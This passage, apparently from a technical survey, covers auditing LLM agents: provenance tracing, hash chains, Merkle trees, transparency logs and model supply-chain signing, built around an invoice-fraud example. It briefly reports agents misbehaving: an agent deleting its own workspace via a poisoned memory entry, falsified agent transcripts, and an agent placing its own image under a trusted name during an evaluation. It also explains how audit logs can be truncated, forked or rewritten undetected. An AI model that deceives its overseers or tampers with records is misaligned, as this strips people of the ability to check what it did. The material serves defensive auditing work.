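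Their own system gives each interaction with the model a number and attaches it to everything the interaction touches. A process passes its number to its children and to any file it writes, and any process that later opens the file gets the number too. When cron opened the script in their test, the number led back to the original request. In a second test, one session planted a malicious instruction in a file that agents read when they start, and the file's number connected that session to a later one that obeyed the instruction.

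Labels of this kind can spread across so much of the machine that they mean very little. AgentLoupe limits the spread by assigning a new number at each new prompt, with a pointer to the previous one. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how many links are false or missing. Agent-Warden labels files in a similar way but keeps the labels in memory, so a restart erases them. If the machine restarts before a scheduled job first runs, the job will look unconnected to the agent that created it.

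Shared accounts cause a different problem, because a record of the account doesn't identify who used it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Nobody can tell which unless the gateway also recorded the program that connected to it. Giving the agent its own account would remove the third possibility.

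Clock errors matter most for joins that rely on time windows. On one machine, the model's responses and the system events share a clock. But if the tool runs on a second machine whose clock is 800 milliseconds slow, an event that happened 200 milliseconds after the model's response would be timestamped 600 milliseconds before it. A 500-millisecond window would miss the event or attach it to the previous response.

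### ExecWeave and the cost of a wrong link

Wong and Chen argue that a false link can do more damage than an admitted gap, because it may lead people to blame one agent for what another did. Their system, ExecWeave, stores the agent's and the operating system's records in separate files and builds one graph from both.

When the agent's record contains a command, ExecWeave searches for a process whose program name or arguments match. The search covers at most three seconds and stops earlier if the tool call ends or the next command arrives. ExecWeave links the command to a process only if exactly one fits, and it marks the link as inferred and non-causal. It also grades each finding by the weakest evidence behind it. Grades run from A, where the operating system attributed the action to a process, to D, for a heuristic match. A separate grade, U, covers support that is missing or that ExecWeave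 can't classify.

A single match can still be the wrong one, partly because of how ExecWeave collects its data. Its portable collector takes periodic snapshots of the running processes, so a process that starts and ends between two snapshots leaves no trace. Wong and Chen ran each of these combinations 30 times:

| Time the process actually ran | Interval between snapshots | Runs in which ExecWeave recorded it |
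|---|---|---|
| About 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 |
| About 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 |
| About 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 |
| About 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 |
| About 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 |

If the snapshots miss the true process but catch a lookalike, the matcher links the lookalike because it is the only match. Wong and Chen reproduced this error with synthetic records. A much simpler rule, which compares only the program's path, did as well as their full matcher on those cases. They report no accuracy rate. Their one test with a real agent system used AutoGen, a framework for groups of agents, with a small model on the same machine. ExecWeave captured all four model calls, linked three agents to the process they ran in and produced a graph of 60 nodes and 61 edges.

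The published overheads vary enormously.

| System | Work that the researchers timed | Added running time | Test of the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Three tasks with the coding agent Claude Code, three runs each | 0.4 to 4.9% | Case studies |
| AgentLoupe | Three tasks with Claude Code, five runs each | 4.5 to 8.0% | Two staged attacks |
| Agent-Warden | 1,000 cycles of starting processes and handling files | 0.2 to 3.5% | One prepared chain, correct in 30 of 30 runs in each of four set-ups |
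| ExecWeave | Three fixed jobs of file and process work | 62.3 to 408.8% | Synthetic records and one real run |

Part of the difference comes from the workloads. Claude Code spends much of its time waiting for a remote model, which hides the overhead of recording. ExecWeave's highest overhead is for a job that takes only 0.09 seconds without it, so start-up time adds a large percentage. But Agent-Warden's overhead stayed below 4% even though its timed work also had no model to wait for. This suggests that kernel probes add much less overhead than repeated snapshots, but nobody has timed the two systems on the same job. Bao and colleagues did compare AgentSight directly with their own system, AgentLoupe. On the same tasks, AgentSight added 1.7 to 4.5% and AgentLoupe added 4.5 to 8.0%. The extra overhead came from passing the labels along.

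### One graph for the whole system

Once the records are joined, an investigator needs a way to ask questions of them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, propose a graph called Agent-BOM, after the "bill of materials" that lists a program's components. For an agent system $S$ they define it as

$$B_S = (A, V, E, \alpha)$$

where $A$ is the set of agents, $V$ the nodes, $E$ the directed edges and $\alpha$ a function that attaches security attributes to the graph.

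The nodes form two layers. The static layer holds what exists before a run, such as models, prompts, tools, code and long-term memory. The runtime layer holds the external inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and observations that arise during the run. Edges connect parts of the static layer to each other, each state of a run to the next, a run to the tools and memory it uses, and one agent to another. The attributes include the source of a piece of text, how far to trust it, and whether a person confirmed an action.

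An audit rule is then a query with four parts,

$$R = \langle v_{entry}, P_{back}, P_{fwd}, C \rangle$$

which are a starting point, a path backward to the origin, a path forward to the effects, and conditions that the whole path must meet. For the invoice run, the rule for tool misuse would work roughly like this:

1. Start at the tool that changes supplier records.
2. Go backward through the action, the decision and the context to the attachment, which has the attribute "unverified".
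3. Go forward to the observation that the account number changed.
4. Report misuse if the arguments were high-risk, untrusted text influenced them, and the effect went beyond the task.

The same structure can also be used to find, for example, which later runs read a poisoned memory entry or which agents received an altered message. Li and colleagues wrote ten rules, one for each agent risk listed by the security organisation OWASP. They tested the rules on four staged attacks against OpenClaw, an agent system that can read local files, run tools and send email. In one attack, the agent stored a deletion command in its memory as a "maintenance rule", retrieved it in a later session and deleted its own workspace. The graph connected the original input to the deletion. Li and colleagues describe the four reconstructions but give no error rate.

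The backward and forward steps are ordinary graph searches, but the conditions in step 4 need judgement, because somebody has to decide whether changing bank details goes beyond "process new invoices". The edge from context to decision runs through the model, so it marks only a possible influence. Wong and Chen warn that people naturally read an edge in such a graph as proof of a cause. Agent-BOM also leaves out low-level operating system events and assumes nobody has tampered with data collection, so it organises the evidence without making it more trustworthy.

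### The case for independent witnesses

An independent witness is a party that keeps its own record of an agent's actions, which neither the agent nor the people who run it can alter. Zhao gives a short proof of why this matters, using two cases. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the second, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so no sound method that reads only the log can conclude that every email had approval. Signing the log doesn't help, because a signature covers only the entries the log contains.

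Disproving the claim takes much less evidence than proving it, since one unapproved email is enough if the record of approvals is complete. The proof assumes that the witness records accurately and that the agent's side may omit entries but never invents them. Even then, it shows that a second record, or something equally strong, is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. The witness must also be on a route that the agent can't avoid.

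Zhao also cites a preprint describing an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log a harness kept about itself. The harness's tamper-evident protection (discussed in the next section) flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

Whether a witness counts as independent depends on who is asking. A gateway run by the company's IT department is independent of the invoice agent and the team behind it, but the unpaid supplier has good reason to treat the whole company as one party and would want the bank's record. Where agents from several organisations work together, each organisation can sign the record of its own agents' actions. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the signature shows only that the organisation stands by the record, not that the action happened.

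*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service that receives an agent's request should sign a receipt. In most of the existing schemes the paper reviews, the signing key belongs to the agent's platform or to a proxy that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could sign false receipts. In the paper's protocol, Sello, only the service has the key. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. The log adds its own timestamp to each entry, so new receipts signed with a stolen key cannot be passed off as old ones.

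The computing cost is small. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 467 bytes to store, not counting the time to send it to a real public log. The other costs are more serious:

- Services have to do the work for somebody else's benefit, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero.
- An agent that deletes local files calls no outside service, so there is no receipt.
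- A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt.
- The public log reveals which service signed each receipt, and receipts for the same authorisation token are visibly connected.
- The log may fail to return every receipt, and the owner can't tell from the ones that arrive.

A receipt also contains only digests of the request and the response, so the owner needs the harness's copy to read them. Figuera presents receipts as a complement to ordinary tracing, because tracing records the agent's prompts, reasoning and choice of tools, while receipts record the agent's actions as observed by the services. Any second record creates another store of possibly sensitive data, and Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to decide the claim.

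The invoice company can get much of the benefit without a new protocol, because its bank already keeps a record that the agent can't edit. By comparing the bank statement with the harness log every day, the company can find payments missing from the log and logged payments that never went through. The 4,800 euro payment would appear in both records with the same amount and account number, so the comparison would confirm that it happened as logged but wouldn't show that the supplier hadn't received the money.

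## How can a reader tell that the records are intact and complete?

The company's daily comparison with its bank statement assumes that nobody has changed the harness log since the harness wrote it. But an attacker may also target the log. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt injection makes an agent send a database query that reads the table of users and then deletes a table called `audit_log`.

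A log can be wrong in four ways, and a safeguard against one of them often does nothing about the others.

| Property | How the invoice log could lack it |
|---|---|
| Unchanged since writing | An administrator replaces the new account number in event 4 with the old one |
| Written by the claimed party | An attacker adds an approval in the clerk's name |
| True when written | The harness logs the payment as 480 euros |
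| Complete | The harness makes a second payment and logs nothing |

Cryptography can show that an entry is unchanged and whose key signed it. Truth and completeness need evidence from outside the log.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns any piece of data into a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. In a hash chain, the harness computes each digest from the new entry and the digest before it:

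$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the entry, $\|$ joins two pieces of data, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Each digest therefore depends on every entry so far.

Suppose someone edits event 4 to hide the change of bank details. The digests below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Event | Digest in the log | Digest recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task received | 7c1e | 7c1e |
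| 2. Email fetched | b05a | b05a |
| 3. Model call | 19f4 | 19f4 |
| 4. Supplier record changed | e3d2 | 50b7 |
| 5. Second model call | 8a60 | c91d |
| 6. Policy check | 2f9b | 04ee |
| 7. Payment call | d417 | 6ba3 |
| 8. Bank receipt | 61c8 | f72f |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 50b7 at event 4, where the log has e3d2. If the editor also replaces e3d2 with 50b7, the mismatch moves to event 5. But if the editor replaces all five digests from event 4 onward, which takes a computer well under a second, the chain is valid again. Only someone who kept a copy of the original final digest, 61c8, can tell that the log has changed.

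Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. If someone deletes events 7 and 8, the first six digests still match, and the log looks like a run that stopped after the policy check. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for agents that design genetic sequences, explains that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. To detect this kind of deletion, an auditor needs the latest digest and the number of entries from a separate source.

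*CATP* (2026), which describes a system that authorises and logs agents' actions on a local machine, reports a test of this on a 600-entry log. An auditor held digests from entries 200 and 400. In separate trials, the testers cut the log to 550 entries and to 350, and the chain's own check passed both times. The digest from entry 400 exposed the cut to 350, because 350 entries can't reproduce it, but neither digest exposed the cut to 550. A company that publishes a digest every 200 entries could therefore lose the whole invoice run without anyone noticing.

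*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) reports that a hash chain revealed tampering at nine of the ten positions tested in a log of 10,000 events, missing only the last event. This result depends on how the attacker behaves. The chain revealed changes to the second-to-last event because the last event still held the old digest. An attacker who deleted both events, or recomputed the digests, would have avoided detection.

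The remedy is to send digests to someone else often, especially before an important action. The invoice company could put the 64-character digest $h_6$ in the reference line of the payment order. The bank would then hold evidence of the first six events, and it has its own record of the last two.

### Merkle trees

If an insurer holds a chain's final digest, the company can show that event 7 belongs to the chain only by handing over every later entry as well. In the invoice run, the only later entry is the bank receipt, but in a log for the whole company there could be hundreds of thousands, many of them about other suppliers.

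A Merkle tree avoids this. The harness computes a digest $d_i = H(e_i)$ for each event, joins neighbouring digests in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one digest, the root, is left.

```
                    root
             /                \
         d1-4                  d5-8
        /    \                /    \
    d1-2      d3-4        d5-6      d7-8
    /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
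   d1  d2    d3  d4      d5  d6    d7  d8
```

To prove that event 7 is in the tree, the company sends the insurer the event and three digests: $d_8$, $d_{5-6}$ and $d_{1-4}$. The insurer then works upward:

1. Hash event 7 to get $d_7$.
2. Compute $d_{7-8} = H(d_7 \,\|\, d_8)$.
3. Compute $d_{5-8} = H(d_{5-6} \,\|\, d_{7-8})$.
4. Compute $H(d_{1-4} \,\|\, d_{5-8})$ and compare it with the root it already holds.

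The proof needs one digest per level, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Since $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$, a proof for one entry in a tree of a million takes about 20 digests, or 640 bytes. The insurer doesn't see the other events, but it could guess a very short one, such as "passed", by hashing likely candidates. The harness should therefore add a random value to each event before hashing it.

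The root changes whenever the log grows, so the insurer also needs to know that the new tree extends the old one. A consistency proof shows this. Suppose the insurer received the root when the log had six events, which was $H(d_{1-4} \,\|\, d_{5-6})$. Once there are eight, the company sends $d_{1-4}$, $d_{5-6}$ and $d_{7-8}$. The insurer checks that the first two digests give the old root and that all three give the new one:

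$$H(d_{1-4} \,\|\, H(d_{5-6} \,\|\, d_{7-8}))$$

If the company had edited event 4 in between, it couldn't find three digests that pass both checks.

The company could still keep two trees and show one to the insurer and the other to the bank, and both would receive valid proofs. In the tests of *Agent Flight Recorder*, a second recorder wrote a forked version of a log, and each version was valid on its own. The testers detected the fork only when they compared the forked version with roots the first recorder had already published. Outsiders therefore have to compare the roots they receive with each other, or all get them from the same public place.

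### Signatures, timestamps and write-once storage

A plain hash chain uses no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can recompute it. One fix is to mix a secret key into each digest, so that an agent without the key can't forge an entry even if it can write to the log. But an auditor needs the same key to check the chain and could also use it to forge entries, so this method is of little use in a dispute between two parties.

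Digital signatures solve that problem with two keys. The harness signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone used the private key, but that could have been the harness, an administrator or a thief. Software and model suppliers sign their files in the same way.

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on four levels:

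- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no digests tie them together.
- Level 2: a hash chain links the entries.
- Level 3: the system signs entries or batches of entries.

A higher level doesn't necessarily include the protections of the one below. A hash chain in an ordinary database is at Level 2, but someone can still delete the end of the log, which Level 1 prevents. A company that holds its own signing key can also rewrite a Level 3 log and sign it again. The scale has no level for digests held by someone other than the company, which is the protection the unpaid supplier would need. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log protects it only from that day on, because someone may already have altered it.

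An outside timestamp limits such rewriting. The company sends a digest of the record to a timestamp service, which adds the time and signs the result. This proves that the record existed by then. It doesn't prove that the payment happened at the time in the log, or that the company wrote the entry straight away. To show that a record is no older than a certain date, the harness can include in it a value that nobody could have known earlier, such as the latest root of a public log.

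Write-once storage prevents changes instead of revealing them. The system blocks attempts to overwrite or delete a file until a set period ends, which would have protected a copy of the `audit_log` table. It can't protect an entry before it reaches storage, and it also preserves false entries. The company also has to consider who can change the retention settings or close the storage account.

### Transparency logs and the IETF's standards

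A transparency log is a Merkle tree that a separate organisation runs in public. The company submits a signed statement, which can be just a digest, and gets back a receipt with an inclusion proof and a signed root. Anyone can ask for consistency proofs to check that the log only grows. Web browsers have relied on such logs for years to detect fraudulent website certificates.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has a working group that applies the idea to supply chains. Its architecture covers signed statements about products such as software, with one issuer per statement. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page gives the following status as of late November 2026:

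- The architecture became RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, in June 2026.
- The programming interface for submitting statements and fetching receipts has approval and is with the RFC Editor, who prepares documents for publication.
- A receipt format for one type of log is on the agenda of the IETF's steering group for 17 December.

The receipts have a standard format from another IETF group. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), published in June as RFC 9942, defines how to encode both inclusion and consistency proofs.

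No such standard exists for agent records yet. The working group's page lists 39 related drafts, and 15 of them have "agent" in the title, including one that is only a notice of discontinuation. Nearly all are individual proposals, which anyone may submit and which expire after six months unless the author renews them. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record format with a SHA-256 chain and optional signatures. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for whole sessions, and *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) covers work that agents pass to one another. A company that adopts any of these now may have to convert its archive later.

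The proposals differ most on who should hold the evidence. Emirdag (2026), in *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, argues that regulators, courts and insurers will not accept a log the operator can change, so an independent party must hold it. The optional signature in Sharif's format wouldn't meet this requirement, because the operator could hold the key. Existing software often doesn't meet it either. The system in *CATP* prepares digests for publication but doesn't publish them periodically, and *BioFirewall* provides a connection to an outside store but doesn't run the store.

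### What the protection costs

Nian and colleagues argue in *Auditable Agents* that it is practical for companies to run checks before execution and keep tamper-evident records. Their main evidence is that Aegis, a program Yuan and colleagues built, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call. Two of Aegis's three authors also worked on *Auditable Agents*.

Aegis intercepts each tool call before the harness runs it. It extracts the text from the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks and personal data, and applies the company's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Yuan and colleagues measured the delay this added to 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation. The median in their histogram was 8.1 milliseconds, which is less than 1% of the time a model call usually takes (1 to 30 seconds). The slowest 5% of checks took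 at least 14.7 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% took at least 23.1.

The 8.3 milliseconds cover extraction, the round trip to the Aegis server, classification and the policy check. The paper doesn't list hashing or signing among these steps, so the timing may not include the work that makes the records tamper-evident. It also excludes human review, which can hold a call for up to five minutes.

Other measurements suggest that the cryptography adds very little delay. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds tool checks into an operating system, reports 0.73 microseconds for one hash-chain write. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, takes about 174 microseconds to run all its checks on a request, mostly to verify signatures. Storing the records can take far longer. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), a chained audit write took a median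 of 39 to 56 microseconds in memory, but 6.34 and 8.87 milliseconds in two product environments. The last two figures come from only 20 and 11 writes.

A fast log can also leave important fields unprotected. In the code Yuan and colleagues print for their chain, each digest covers the record's identifier, the agent, the tool call, the time and the previous digest, but not the policy decision. If the full program works the same way, someone could change "blocked" to "allowed" without breaking the chain. Yuan and colleagues tested how well Aegis blocks attacks, how fast it is and how often it raises false alarms, but they report no attempt to tamper with the log.

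### Entries that were false from the start

Signing the falsified agent transcripts found in 2026 would only have made them look more trustworthy. The best protection is to have the component closest to each event record it. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to write the records because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Their design assumes that nobody has compromised the harness.

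Auditors can also search a log for entries that contradict each other. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) describes a check that scans an agent's stored entries for any item whose trust level rises without a signed authorisation. The check would flag the invoice attachment if it were labelled "external, unverified" at event 2 and "trusted" at event 4, but not if the harness had labelled it "trusted" from the beginning.

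The bank statement would expose a payment logged as 480 euros, but not a false entry about the clerk's approval.

### Entries that are missing

Common remedies for missing entries include numbered events, receipts from outside services, and heartbeats. A heartbeat is a message sent regularly to an outside party, for example once a minute, stating that the harness is running and how many events it has logged. Each of the three works in only some cases.

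| What went wrong | Sequence numbers | Heartbeats with a count | Receipts from services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes event 4 | Reveal it, unless the person renumbers the rest | Reveal it if a count went out after event 4 | Reveal it if the accounting system issues them |
| Someone deletes events 7 and 8 | Miss it | Reveal it if a count went out after event 8 | Reveal it |
| The harness crashes after paying but before logging the payment | Miss it | Show that the harness stopped, not that it paid | Reveal it |
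| The harness makes a second payment and never logs it | Miss it | Miss it | Reveal it |
| The agent deletes a local file by a route that nobody logs | Miss it | Miss it | Miss it |

Sequence numbers and heartbeats both depend on the harness counting correctly. If it never logs the second payment, the numbers have no gap and the heartbeat has the wrong total. Heartbeats also leave the time between messages unchecked, and the whole invoice run could take less than a minute. A missing heartbeat may mean only that the network was down.

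The harness can deal with the crash by logging each action twice, once before it starts and once when the result arrives. If the log showed a payment order without a result, the investigator would know to ask the bank. The harness should also refuse to act when it can't write to the log, although a full disk would then stop the company from making any payments.

Receipts can expose a dishonest harness, but some may never reach the owner. The bank could help the owner notice missing receipts by numbering them or signing a daily total for each account. Its total still wouldn't include a payment from an account at another bank.

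With a complete record from the service, the company can measure the gap directly. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for a proxy that checks agents' permissions, sets out such a test:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{calls seen by the service that have a log entry}}{\text{all calls seen by the service}}$$

If the bank received 1,000 orders and the log has 998 of them, completeness is 99.8%, and someone has to explain the two missing orders. *Mandato* proposes restarting the proxy and interrupting its decision service during the test, because entries are most likely to go missing then. The target is 100%, but there are no results yet. Calls that reach neither the proxy nor the bank aren't counted in either total.

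Shah and Kathrotia list further ways for an attacker to keep an action out of the log. The attacker can steer the agent to a tool that nobody records, flood the harness with events, or overflow the buffer that holds entries before they reach the disk. Shah and Kathrotia consider unrecorded tools and flooding unsolved problems.

### When the log is gone

Sometimes only the agents' final text survives, for instance because someone copied it into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an auditor can still tell which of several agents wrote each part. *Auditable Agents* uses the results as evidence that an investigation can continue even if a log is missing.

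The method, implicit execution tracing, puts a hidden statistical mark in the text. Each agent has a secret key. As the agent writes, the key and the preceding few tokens make some next tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less. An auditor who has all the keys gives each token $j$ a score $x_j(a)$ for how well it fits the pattern of agent $a$, and averages the scores over a window of $w$ tokens:

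$$f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w} \sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a)$$

The agent with the highest average score probably wrote that passage, and a lasting shift in the scores marks where another agent took over.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8 to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. The best alternative without hidden marks reached 72.9 to 76.6%. Older marking methods came within 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points of the new one in each setting, so most of the benefit seems to come from having a mark at all.

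Finding the agent responsible for a failure is much harder. The researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed runs and had a language model look for the responsible agent in three ways.

| How the model searched | Names present, no marks | Names removed, no marks | Names removed, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 0% | 21.5% |
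| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 0% | 22.0% |

The large improvement over 0 to 4.2% is unsurprising, because a model can hardly name the right agent when the transcript contains no names. Even with the marks, it blamed the wrong agent in more than three-quarters of the cases. If a run had four agents, a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. The marks also helped little in finding the step where the run went wrong. The success rate was 4.5 to 14.7% with them and 3.2 to 10.3% without them.

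The method works only if every agent carries the mark from the start, which requires control over how the model picks its tokens. Heavy rewriting weakens the mark, and the researchers did not test attempts to forge or remove it. For the invoice company, the method could at best identify which agent wrote a surviving message about the payment. It couldn't recover an account number or an approval that left no trace in the text.

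## How do supply chain controls show which components were running?

A log of the invoice run can be complete and unaltered and still not show that a component was faulty. The entry for event 4 shows that the accounting tool replaced the supplier's bank details at the model's request. A tampered copy of that tool could have stored a different account number from the one the model sent and then returned an ordinary result. To rule this out, an investigator has to know which copy of the tool was running that morning and where it came from.

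### What can be replaced

An agent's behaviour depends on many parts besides the harness, and other people make most of them.

| Component | How it can change unnoticed | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Someone replaces a file at the model hub or on the company's disk | One digest for the whole set of files |
| Training and evaluation data | Someone adds poisoned examples before training | A digest of each dataset, in a signed statement about the model |
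| System prompt | An employee edits a configuration file | A digest of the text |
| Tool server | The vendor changes the code behind the same tool name | A digest of the program, if the company runs it |
| Skill or plugin | The agent downloads a new one in the middle of a run | A digest of the whole folder when it loads |
| Software package | The installer accepts a newer release | A digest of every installed package |
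| Container image (a program bundled with everything it needs to run) | Someone points the image's name at a different image | The image's digest |
| Memory store | Every run writes to it | A digest of a snapshot, and the source of each entry |

Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which an agent discovers and calls tools. Chen and colleagues point out that adding a tool under MCP is a supply chain decision, because outside developers write and distribute the tools independently. Public registries hold tens of thousands of these servers. Memory poses a different problem, because nobody can approve one digest in advance for something that is supposed to change. Chen and colleagues found that research on agent security has paid little attention to memory integrity.

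### Digests and pinned versions

The easiest control is to pin each dependency by specifying the exact version to install instead of accepting the newest. Pinning the digest as well is stronger, because the installer then rejects a file with different content even if its name and version number are right. Pinned dependencies don't receive security fixes automatically, so somebody has to review and update the pins. Pinning also keeps a malicious version in place if that was the version pinned.

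A package usually brings in dependencies, and those bring in others. If a company pins only the packages it chose itself, the versions of the others can change. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version and digest of every package, including indirect dependencies. The digest of a container image goes further and covers every file in the image.

A matching digest shows only that two files are identical. An investigator needs a signed statement to find out who made a file and what it was made from.

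### in-toto, Sigstore and SLSA

An attestation is a signed statement about a component, and in-toto is an open format for writing one. An in-toto statement has a subject, which lists the files by name and digest, and a predicate, which contains the claim. The developer ralphbean points out in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that model signatures, build records and bills of materials can all be in-toto statements with different predicates. An investigator who has a file's digest can therefore search for all of these records at once.

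Someone also has to sign the statement, and a long-lived signing key is a liability because a thief can use it for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this in three steps:

1. The signer gets a login token from an identity provider such as GitHub.
2. Sigstore checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties a fresh key to that identity.
3. The signer signs the statement and discards the key, and a public transparency log keeps a record of the signature.

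Anyone who checks the signature compares the identity in the certificate with the one they expect. There is no permanent key to steal, but an attacker who gets the login token at the right moment can sign as its owner.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades build systems by how hard it is to forge or corrupt the provenance they produce. CoSAI recommends adapting SLSA to agents and models. The current version is 1.2. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels.

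| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | Nothing |
| Build L1 | Provenance exists, though possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as a release from the wrong version of the code |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

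All four levels concern the build, so a platform that meets Build L3 can still package malicious source code. Version 1.2 adds a source track, which covers how a change got into the source code, including whether it went through the required review. Another track, for the build environment, is still a draft.

### Signing a model

A model often consists of many files, including weights, configuration and the tokenizer that splits text into tokens. If the producer signed each file separately, a customer would have to collect and check every signature and could still end up with files from different versions. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, from the Open Source Security Foundation, uses a manifest instead. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the foundation's launch of version 1.0 of the software in April 2025.

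CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes a procedure for signing a model. The producer computes a digest for each file, lists the digests in an in-toto statement and signs the list. The customer checks the signature, recomputes the digests from the files on disk and compares them. Because each file has its own digest, the customer can hash files in parallel. If one processor core hashes 1 GB a second, a 140 GB model takes 140 seconds on one core but about 10 seconds on 14, provided the disk can read that fast. The procedure can also produce a single root digest for the whole model, which is short enough to include in every trace.

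If the producer signs the weights only at publication, an insider could have altered them after training, and the signature would cover the altered version. CoSAI therefore advises producers to sign as early as possible, and customers to verify the signature right after download and, ideally, again just before loading the model into memory.

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, a security vendor that helped develop OMS, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting the format too. These reports are evidence that producers sign models, but they don't show whether customers check the signatures. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, its packaged model software, compares checksums automatically, while customers have to run the signature check themselves. A checksum catches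 a damaged download, but if an attacker can replace both the model and its checksum on the server, only the signature reveals the swap.

### Bills of materials

For an AI system, a bill of materials can list the base model, the training datasets and the software dependencies. The two main formats are SPDX, an international standard (ISO/IEC 5962) since 2021, and CycloneDX, from OWASP. CoSAI considers SPDX as a possible format for model manifests but finds that it does more than signing requires.

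The inventory is most useful when someone announces that a package is malicious, because the company can search it in minutes. But it helps only if it lists the component. In ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, Idan Dardikman, a co-founder of the security company Koi, complains that MCP servers have the same privileges as the assistants that use them but don't appear in any asset inventory. A bill of materials also describes the system as its developers shipped it, so a skill that the agent downloads during a run would be recorded only in the trace, if at all.

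### From a trace to an approval

Suppose the harness records the digest of the accounting tool's image at event 4, and that the digest begins with 9f2c. The investigator can then work outward from the trace:

1. Search the company's store of attestations for statements about 9f2c. One is a build record with the source repository, the exact version of the code and the build platform.
2. Check the signature, and check that the signer is the build platform the company expects. A valid signature from an unknown builder fails this test.
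3. Look for an approval of the same digest. The build record doesn't contain one, so it has to come from a separate statement.

SLSA's verification summary attestation is a suitable format for the approval. A trusted verifier checks the build record, the source review and perhaps a vulnerability scan, then signs one summary of the result. The invoice company's security team could sign such a summary for every tool it allows. A review in the tool's own source repository is a different kind of approval, because it shows only that the vendor's developers accepted the code.

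If no attestation matches 9f2c, the tool may be a tampered copy, or somebody may have lost the attestation. If the build record exists but the approval is missing, the tool is probably a genuine release that an automatic update installed before anyone at the company reviewed it. In the invoice run everything would match, so the investigator could move on from the tool to what the model had read.

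An inventory of 500 digests takes only 16 KB. The harness can store it once, like the system prompt, and add an entry to the trace for anything the agent loads later. The harness must compute the digests from the files it actually loads. If it copies them from a configuration file, the trace shows what the company meant to run, which may differ from what ran.

The harness still produces these records itself, so a compromised harness could record the approved digests and load something else. A report signed by the hardware, discussed in the next section, can help with this problem.

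### Where the chain breaks

The search can't begin if the trace has only a name. A container image's tag, such as "accounting-tool:stable", is a readable label that its owner can point at a different image at any time. An investigator can look up the tag's current image but may be unable to find out which image it pointed to on the day of the payment. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, an agent in a security evaluation placed its own image in an internal cache under a trusted image's name, although OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it. A log of image names alone would look the same whether or not a workload had received the substitute.

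Version numbers are better than tags, but they have the same weakness wherever someone can replace a file without changing its number.

Tools hosted by a vendor are harder to verify because the company never has the program and so can't hash it. The company can record a digest of the tool's definition (its name, description and parameters), but the vendor can change the underlying code without changing the definition. If the accounting service started copying every invoice to a third party, the digest in the company's traces could stay the same.

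The company can ask the vendor to return a build digest, preferably signed, with each response. If an honest vendor later discovers a bad release, both sides can use the digests to work out which calls it affected. But a dishonest vendor can return any digest, so for a sensitive tool, the company is safer getting the program from the vendor and running a pinned copy, if the vendor allows it. Models that a company reaches over the internet have the same problem as hosted tools.

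### An email tool and a model library

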